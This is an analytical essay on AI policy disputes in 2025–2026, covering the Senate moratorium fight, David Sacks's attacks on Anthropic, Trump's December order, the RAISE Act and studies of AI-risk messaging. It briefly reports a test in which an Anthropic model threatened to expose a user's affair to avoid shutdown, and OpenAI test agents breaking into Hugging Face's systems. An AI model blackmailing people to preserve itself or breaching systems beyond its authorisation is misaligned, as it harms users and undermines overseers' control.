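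Cruz then needed the support of Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the most vocal Republican opponent. Her state's ELVIS Act protects musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices. The two agreed on a five-year moratorium with exemptions for some state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Opponents told her that a loophole would still put Tennessee's protections for children and artists at risk, and she withdrew her support. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

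The opponents had little in common beyond the vote they wanted:

| Opponents | Grounds they gave |
|---|---|
| Blackburn | States were protecting children, creators and conservatives from large technology companies while Congress failed to act. |
| Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee | States needed their consumer protection laws, including those on robocalls and deepfakes. |
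| Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas | States had a right to regulate AI. |
| Steve Bannon, a podcaster and former Trump adviser, and the activist Mike Davis | The moratorium was a gift to technology monopolies. |
| Parents whose children had died after online harms | Technology companies had to remain accountable. |
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | AI was changing too fast for a ten-year ban on state laws without a federal standard. |

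Accounts of the defeat mostly credit people concerned with ordinary harms. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* says labour groups, state officials and child privacy advocates "carried the day". In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (Office of Senator Blackburn), the senator stressed that 37 state attorneys general had also spoken out, and gave fake songs, sexual images and stalking by drones as examples of harm. Cantwell also listed everyday harms in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Gundani (2025), in an analysis for George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, thought the dispute was really about federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states.

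AI safety groups took part in the campaign, but according to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, they objected that the moratorium would let the industry escape accountability for its products. Amodei came closest to an argument from catastrophic risk. In the *New York Times* that June, he described a test in which one of Anthropic's models had threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down, and he called the moratorium "too blunt an instrument". A few Republicans also worried about the technology itself. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill without noticing the provision, said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

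The conservatives made their own origin claim against the companies. Bannon's programme employs a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, and tells its audience that technology executives want to replace human beings. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres also trace AI companies to transhumanism, though they share almost none of Bannon's politics. In the moratorium fight, however, Davis and Bannon relied on a simpler complaint. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* quotes Davis urging viewers to stop an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". He said he also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks and Cruz.

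Trump appears to have followed that advice in public. According to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), he said nothing specific about the moratorium, although his commerce secretary endorsed it. Cruz claimed that Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement".

The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a reporter who counted only three likely Republican opponents shortly before the end. Once Blackburn had left the deal, Cruz could not win, and nobody gained by supporting him. Even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. The only vote against the amendment came from Thom Tillis, who was opposing every amendment on principle.

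Cruz had spent much of 2024 writing letters about Open Philanthropy's grants. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, he blamed his defeat on China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", among others. The article does not list effective altruists among those he blamed.

### Sacks against Anthropic

Sacks gave another explanation for state AI laws in October, after Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". It compared people to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI, Clark wrote, find a real creature they don't fully understand. He expected the technology to keep improving and admitted he was afraid.

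On 14 October Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Krishnan joined in with posts about what he called the EA lobby, and advised safety organisations to talk to people "in the real world" who were using and selling AI.

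Sacks's factual claim, that Anthropic had caused the wave of state laws, is wrong. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and most concerned matters such as deepfakes, chatbots and automated decisions. The law that the White House disliked most, which Colorado passed in 2024, deals with discrimination. Anthropic did endorse California's SB 53, but it had been unenthusiastic about a similar bill in New York, the RAISE Act. In June Clark had said publicly that he worried the RAISE Act's fines might endanger smaller companies, an odd concern for someone pursuing the strategy Sacks alleged.

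The claim about motive is harder to refute. Anthropic markets itself as the careful company, so rules that require care may help it, and it was better prepared than most rivals to publish a safety framework. But SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its requirements, which gives start-ups a small advantage over Anthropic. To prove his accusation, Sacks would have needed to show that the law harmed start-ups indirectly, perhaps because they build on the large companies' models.

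Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing, since Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. In a longer answer on 21 October, Amodei pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and to Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department. He said that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. These replies addressed Sacks's charge about capture but did not discuss Clark's fear, which readers had to judge from his essay.

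Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". He said Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were also trying to deploy AI safely, and criticised other laboratories without naming them. Sacks answered that Hoffman was a leading funder of "lawfare" against Trump, and that his endorsement was "all we needed to know". Hoffman had paid for part of a lawsuit against Trump. That might explain his dislike of the administration, but it is irrelevant to whether Anthropic tests its models properly. Hoffman's praise was also weak evidence, because he offered little support for it beyond his own judgement.

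In a further post, Sacks denied that he was using his office against Anthropic. He noted that the government had approved the company's products for federal agencies, and said that the company had cast itself as an opponent of the president. As evidence he could point to Amodei's support for Kamala Harris in 2024 and to the Biden officials Anthropic had hired, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the federal AI Safety Institute. This political grievance is fairly well documented, but it would be just as true whether or not AI is dangerous.

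### Counting the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November Sacks widened the accusation from one company to a network of donors, which he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic* and had spent several years mapping the groups that warn of extinction and their funders. In December 2023 she published an article with the headline claim that effective altruism had funded this "ecosystem" with half a billion dollars. The main donors on her map include Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

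Much of the information was public, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and American nonprofits file tax returns. Weiss-Blatt collected it, making it easier for legislators to see which groups share a donor.

But half a billion dollars is the total for a whole field over many years. It covers technical research, university centres and student training as well as advocacy, so it doesn't measure lobbying. The total also depends on which grants are counted. Open Philanthropy gave large grants to Georgetown's CSET, where many analysts study Chinese technology and computer chips. Counting all of that money as spending on the risk of AI doom means treating those analysts' work as part of that cause.

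A larger funding total does not necessarily mean that the campaign for regulation has grown, because a single gift can change the total so much. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that the institute valued in its accounts at about $665 million. Including that gift would more than double a total of half a billion dollars, although the institute kept much of the money for later use and Buterin is not a typical effective altruist.

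Sacks also needed to compare the funding he criticised with the funding on his own side. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation of AI, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million, which it had raised in a few months and meant to spend on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among its main backers. Grants to university laboratories are hard to compare with spending on television advertisements, but anyone worried about money distorting the debate should list both.

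Sacks's own interests soon came under scrutiny too. On 30 November the *New York Times* reported that he had kept hundreds of investments in technology companies, many with ties to AI, while advising the president. He said that he had followed the government's ethics rules, sold other holdings and lost money by serving. Government lawyers had approved the arrangement. If investments are a reason to discount an opinion, they are a reason to discount Sacks's opinion of state AI laws as well as Amodei's.

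Sacks had argued about the technology itself at least once, in August, when he wrote that the "doomer narratives" were wrong because no company had pulled far ahead with a self-improving machine and several leading models performed about equally well. That was a fair point against forecasts of one laboratory suddenly dominating the world, but a weaker one against Norbert Wiener's or Yoshua Bengio's argument, since several companies may all build machines they can't control.

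### The December order

Supporters of preemption tried again after the Senate vote. In November Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty sets of state rules, and Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill. They failed because governors and some of their own members objected again.

Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December. A president can't cancel a state law by himself, so the order works indirectly:

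- The attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists the state laws it considers most burdensome.
- Agencies may withhold some broadband and other grants from states with such laws.
- Sacks and Kratsios draft a federal law to replace many of the state rules.

The order cites the cost to companies, especially start-ups, of obeying fifty different regimes, and the danger that states will force models to give false answers. Its example of that danger is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. A draft leaked in November also attacked California's SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. The signed version omits that passage and does not mention effective altruism or Anthropic.

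The drafters seem to have learned from July, when Blackburn and the bereaved parents fought over child safety. They told Sacks and Kratsios not to propose overriding state laws on that subject. In this case, the opponents who talked about children visibly changed an official text.

### New York's RAISE Act and Alex Bores

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, just over a week after Trump's order. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the State Assembly with a degree in computer science, had written it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported it. The version the legislature passed in June would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

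Hochul negotiated a milder law. As in California, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California normally requires. The maximum fine fell from $30 million to $3 million. Hochul said the Act built on California's framework to create a common standard while the federal government lagged behind. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result but said they would still prefer a federal law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

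By then Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, and Leading the Future had chosen him in November as its first target. The committee's leaders said bills like his would weaken American competitiveness and create a patchwork of state rules. Trump's order is based on the same objections, which don't depend on who first worried about AI.

One of the committee's early advertisements to voters attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that serves the immigration authorities. Bores said he had left because of the company's immigration work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was among the committee's backers, so Palantir was presumably not his reason for opposing Bores. The committee had evidently concluded that Democrats in Manhattan would care more about immigration raids than about AI rules or effective altruism.

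Bores used the attacks to raise money and to present himself as the candidate whom AI investors feared. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards, and an allied committee spent money on Bores's behalf. Critics of the safety camp could now point to a corporate contribution to an election, which is better evidence of political influence than old research grants. The vote took place in June 2026, six months after Hochul signed the Act, so the outcome could not have affected her decision.

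### After the summer of 2026

The bluntest official use of the origin claim came in early 2026, in a dispute over military AI. The Defense Department wanted Anthropic to accept any lawful military use of its models, but Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company "radical left". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'".

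Hegseth, a cabinet member, linked the decision to effective altruism when he announced it. But the dispute over contract terms is enough to explain the decision, and he would hardly have accepted the same refusal from a company with no ties to effective altruism. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

In March Sacks stepped down as AI adviser and became co-chairman of the president's council of science advisers, whose members include Andreessen. That month the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a federal law that would override many state rules.

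In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the incident the following month in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Both companies acknowledged it, so people did not have to trust a philosopher or a donor to learn of it. The incident made it harder to call the idea of AI systems acting outside their developers' control "speculative", though it did not show that AI would kill everyone.

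Trump still resisted binding rules. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and he promised never to "stifle" the technology. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump's reasons that month were about American strength and his own judgement rather than effective altruists. He was willing to sign with a company he had called radical seven months earlier.

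### Signs of influence on the four decisions

Neither of Trump's January orders repeats the claim that effective altruists were behind Biden's policy. The closest language is the Republican platform's "Radical Leftwing ideas," which refers to a different group. Revoking Biden's order did move policy in the direction accelerationists wanted. But Trump had promised to do it in 2023 and cancelled 77 other actions at the same time, so he would almost certainly have revoked it even if nobody had mentioned doomers.

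Sacks and his allies lost the vote on the moratorium. The result suited safety advocates, but the senators who led the opposition spoke of children, musicians, consumers and the states. Those concerns, together with the threat to broadband money, are enough to explain the result, including Blackburn's opposition, without any appeal to Turing or Hinton.

Sacks helped to shape the December order and plainly believed what he wrote about Anthropic, so of Trump's 2025 decisions, this is the one that arguments from origins are most likely to have influenced. But the signed text gives other reasons, and Sacks had already supported preemption in the spring, months before his posts about fear-mongering and the Doomer Industrial Complex. He may have thought the same about effective altruists all along, but large companies and investors wanted preemption for their own reasons, and a White House that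 favoured deregulation needed little further reason to support it.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which Leading the Future had attacked, and she did not repeat the critics' claims about the safety camp. The final law was weaker than advocates had wanted. Hinton and Bengio's support may have helped Bores win votes in the legislature, but Hochul pointed to California when she explained the final text. The Californian precedent and industry pressure explain the law's terms better than the scientists' support does.

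## Experiments and surveys on whether messengers and origins change minds

Politicians seldom say who persuaded them, and the reasons they give in public may not be their real ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing different messages to different people and comparing their opinions afterwards. In experiments on AI warnings, they have mostly varied the content of the message and have hardly studied who delivers it or who paid for it.

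### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics in the AI ethics camp often said that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

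Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

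The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
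| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently make people worry less about present harms. The critics' best evidence is that the perceived impact of present harms fell in the May experiment. That fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment.

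These results address only part of the critics' complaint. Participants saw a few headlines once, whereas newspapers repeated the warning for years. Participants could also rate one danger higher without rating another lower, but a committee with little time has to choose between them. A survey of the public therefore can't test Suresh Venkatasubramanian's worry about Congress's limited attention.

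Participants in the experiments also thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, which is bad news for safety advocates. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in campaigning and policy, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The senators who defeated the moratorium on state laws also talked about familiar harms.

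### Changing opinions in one sitting

A longer text can have a larger effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans packets of articles and asked for their views before and after reading. Four of the packets explained AI neutrally, either in human terms, such as "how they think", or in mechanical ones. The choice of terms had little or no effect on the views of the 718 people who read them. Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about AI catastrophe, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, and their views shifted substantially. The researchers left those excerpts as published, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of their tone or any experts they cited.

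Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, which critics placed at the centre of the fringe, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In March 2026 he took part in an event about the book at Harvard, where 89 people answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 per cent after the event. Of the people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

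This is weak evidence about the public, since people who go to such an event are already curious, and Soares was measuring his own success. It does show that a speaker from MIRI can win over newcomers. But many of them may never have heard of MIRI, and no one tested whether hearing it called a cult beforehand would have made them harder to persuade.

### Changing the messenger

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attributes the same extinction warning to a scientist, a chief executive and an activist, or that discloses the warning's funders to only some readers. The closest test on AI is an online experiment about its environmental effects, in which researchers varied whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. The choice of messenger made little difference, but people who read negative messages became more supportive of regulation.

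Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to the subject but did not test it cleanly. He surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned them to read one of four texts, by Stuart Russell; Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wrote an early warning about new technologies; Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and a *Wired* journalist who did not mention extinction. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but Field could not show that any text changed opinions more than another. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. The texts also made different arguments, so Russell's reasoning, rather than his reputation, may have convinced readers.

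One reader made an origin claim by objecting that the text, apparently Aschenbrenner's, resembled the thinking in Ray Kurzweil's books. The reader also argued that this thinking was wrong to extrapolate from computing power to human-level intelligence, an ordinary argument that didn't depend on the comparison to Kurzweil.

Studies of other scientific disputes offer analogies. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), by the psychologist Ralph Barnes and colleagues, reports two experiments with 439 students and 199 other adults. Participants read scientific claims followed by an attack on the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. Alleging that the scientist had a conflict of interest reduced belief in the claim about as much as attacking the evidence did.

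Disclosed funding can have a similar effect on professionals. In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. Doctors discounted company-funded trials even when the methods were rigorous.

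If these results carry over to AI, the funding claim was the critics' most promising argument, ahead of the one from the history of eugenics. But they may not carry over fully. A drug company profits if its drug looks good, while Open Philanthropy's interest in AI is harder to describe, and readers may regard a charity's money differently. Participants in such experiments also hear no reply from the funder, whereas Politico included a response from Open Philanthropy's spokesman in the same article.

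In a 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, Americans read statements by a fictional climate scientist. He could urge action on climate change without losing credibility, and lost some only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio may therefore lose little credibility by speaking out in general, and more by supporting a particular bill.

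Americans also rate their profession rather poorly. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compares views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on qualities such as credibility and lack of bias. AI scientists were rated lower, and their ratings did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although opinion of them was less politically divided. Respondents worried most about unintended consequences. This worry gives people little reason to trust AI scientists in general, but it may help Hinton, who shares it.

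### Who has heard of effective altruism

An attack on effective altruists can put off only people who already know who they are or learn it from the attack. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. It estimates that 12 per cent would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. The estimate for effective altruism fell to between 1 and 2 per cent when people had to explain what it was.

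Earlier surveys gave similar results. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, which examines a YouGov poll from around the time of Sam Bankman-Fried's trial, estimates familiarity at 3 per cent, or about 1 per cent with stricter checks. In *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, fewer people claimed to know the term than claimed to know molecular gastronomy.

The other names critics mentioned were hardly better known in 2025. Only 5 per cent of people claimed to have heard of longtermism and 4 per cent of Open Philanthropy, and about as many claimed to have heard of Nick Bostrom as of an invented person. Bankman-Fried was the exception at 20 per cent, which may be why critics mentioned him so often. People who had heard of his exchange, FTX, rated effective altruism about a point lower than others who knew the movement, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.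 Still, between 65 and 70 per cent of people who knew the movement had a positive view of it, and 20 to 28 per cent had a negative one.

When Rethink Priorities also described the movement, including its interest in AI, to people who had not heard of it, 57 per cent responded positively and 7 per cent negatively. The description was friendly, presenting the movement as using evidence to find the best ways of doing good. Marc Andreessen's description would surely have produced different results. Republicans were less positive than Democrats (50 per cent against 67), and their opinion had fallen more since the previous year. David Sacks and Pete Hegseth attacked the movement by name after the survey, so awareness and dislike of it may both have grown.

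These numbers help explain why Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores over Palantir rather than effective altruism. But people who had attended elite universities were more likely to know of effective altruism, and congressional offices and newspapers employ many of them. Accusations of ties to the movement could therefore have mattered more in Washington than these surveys of the public suggest.

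### What legislators told the people who briefed them

Most accounts of how legislators respond to the extinction warning come from campaigners. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with members of the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. García Martínez works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligent machines. She found that 80 to 85 per cent of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

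García Martínez says she appeals to authority because she feels she lacks the standing to convince politicians alone. When she tells them that AI could cause extinction, they ask how. So she reads out the 2023 extinction statement, hands over the list of signatories and explains who Hinton and Bengio are. Some politicians look down the page and remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Gates is famous but is not an AI scientist, so at least part of the list's effect seems to come from prominence. In her own advice on explaining unfamiliar ideas, she quotes a LessWrong essay by Yudkowsky.

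Some of the politicians did make one kind of argument from origins, telling her that technology executives were exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investment. She calls this a fair concern but points to Hinton's departure from Google and to employees who were willing to give up valuable shares to speak out. Her list of other difficulties includes unimpressive experiences with chatbots, despair about regulating anything online, and a belief that company boards would stop dangerous projects, but not effective altruism.

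In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that one in three of the politicians she met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign statement, which begins by citing "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs". Staff and members of Parliament had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, she writes, more than 100 politicians had supported the statement.

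She gives several reasons, besides the scientists, why politicians signed. The first signatures were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues. Constituents wrote to their representatives, and sexual deepfakes made AI's harms harder to ignore. A trusted colleague may have been more persuasive than a Nobel laureate. ControlAI also showed politicians a YouGov poll it had commissioned, in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. As with the polls on SB 1047, the result may depend on the wording, but the poll gave politicians a reason to sign that was unrelated to Hinton.

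By May 2026 the number of politicians supporting ControlAI's campaign had reached 125, and about 48.5 per cent of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. These figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Its two writers belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. They conclude that ControlAI recruited politicians unusually quickly, but signing a statement is easier than passing a law. They also count at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters over roughly the same period, compared with about one for ControlAI.

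Campaigners' reports of their own success are weak evidence, even when they are honest. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email, and the campaigners want readers to fund or imitate their work. ControlAI could learn more by showing the list of signatories to a random half of the politicians it meets. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how many would have signed after hearing only the argument.

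Independent research on legislators is scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, but only of local officials. Much of the evidence on Congress comes from advocates. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023. García Martínez quotes another advocate, who in February 2025 met a member of Congress unaware that the workings of language models are hard to interpret. Such a person would have had little reason to doubt Andreessen Horowitz's false claim that researchers had solved this problem.

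Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, knew the subject much better and had signed the extinction statement. A year later he was co-chairing a House task force on AI and was not convinced that Congress needed to crack down on frontier models. "Okay, maybe we should be scared," he said in Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, but he wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we’re trying to stop" before legislating.
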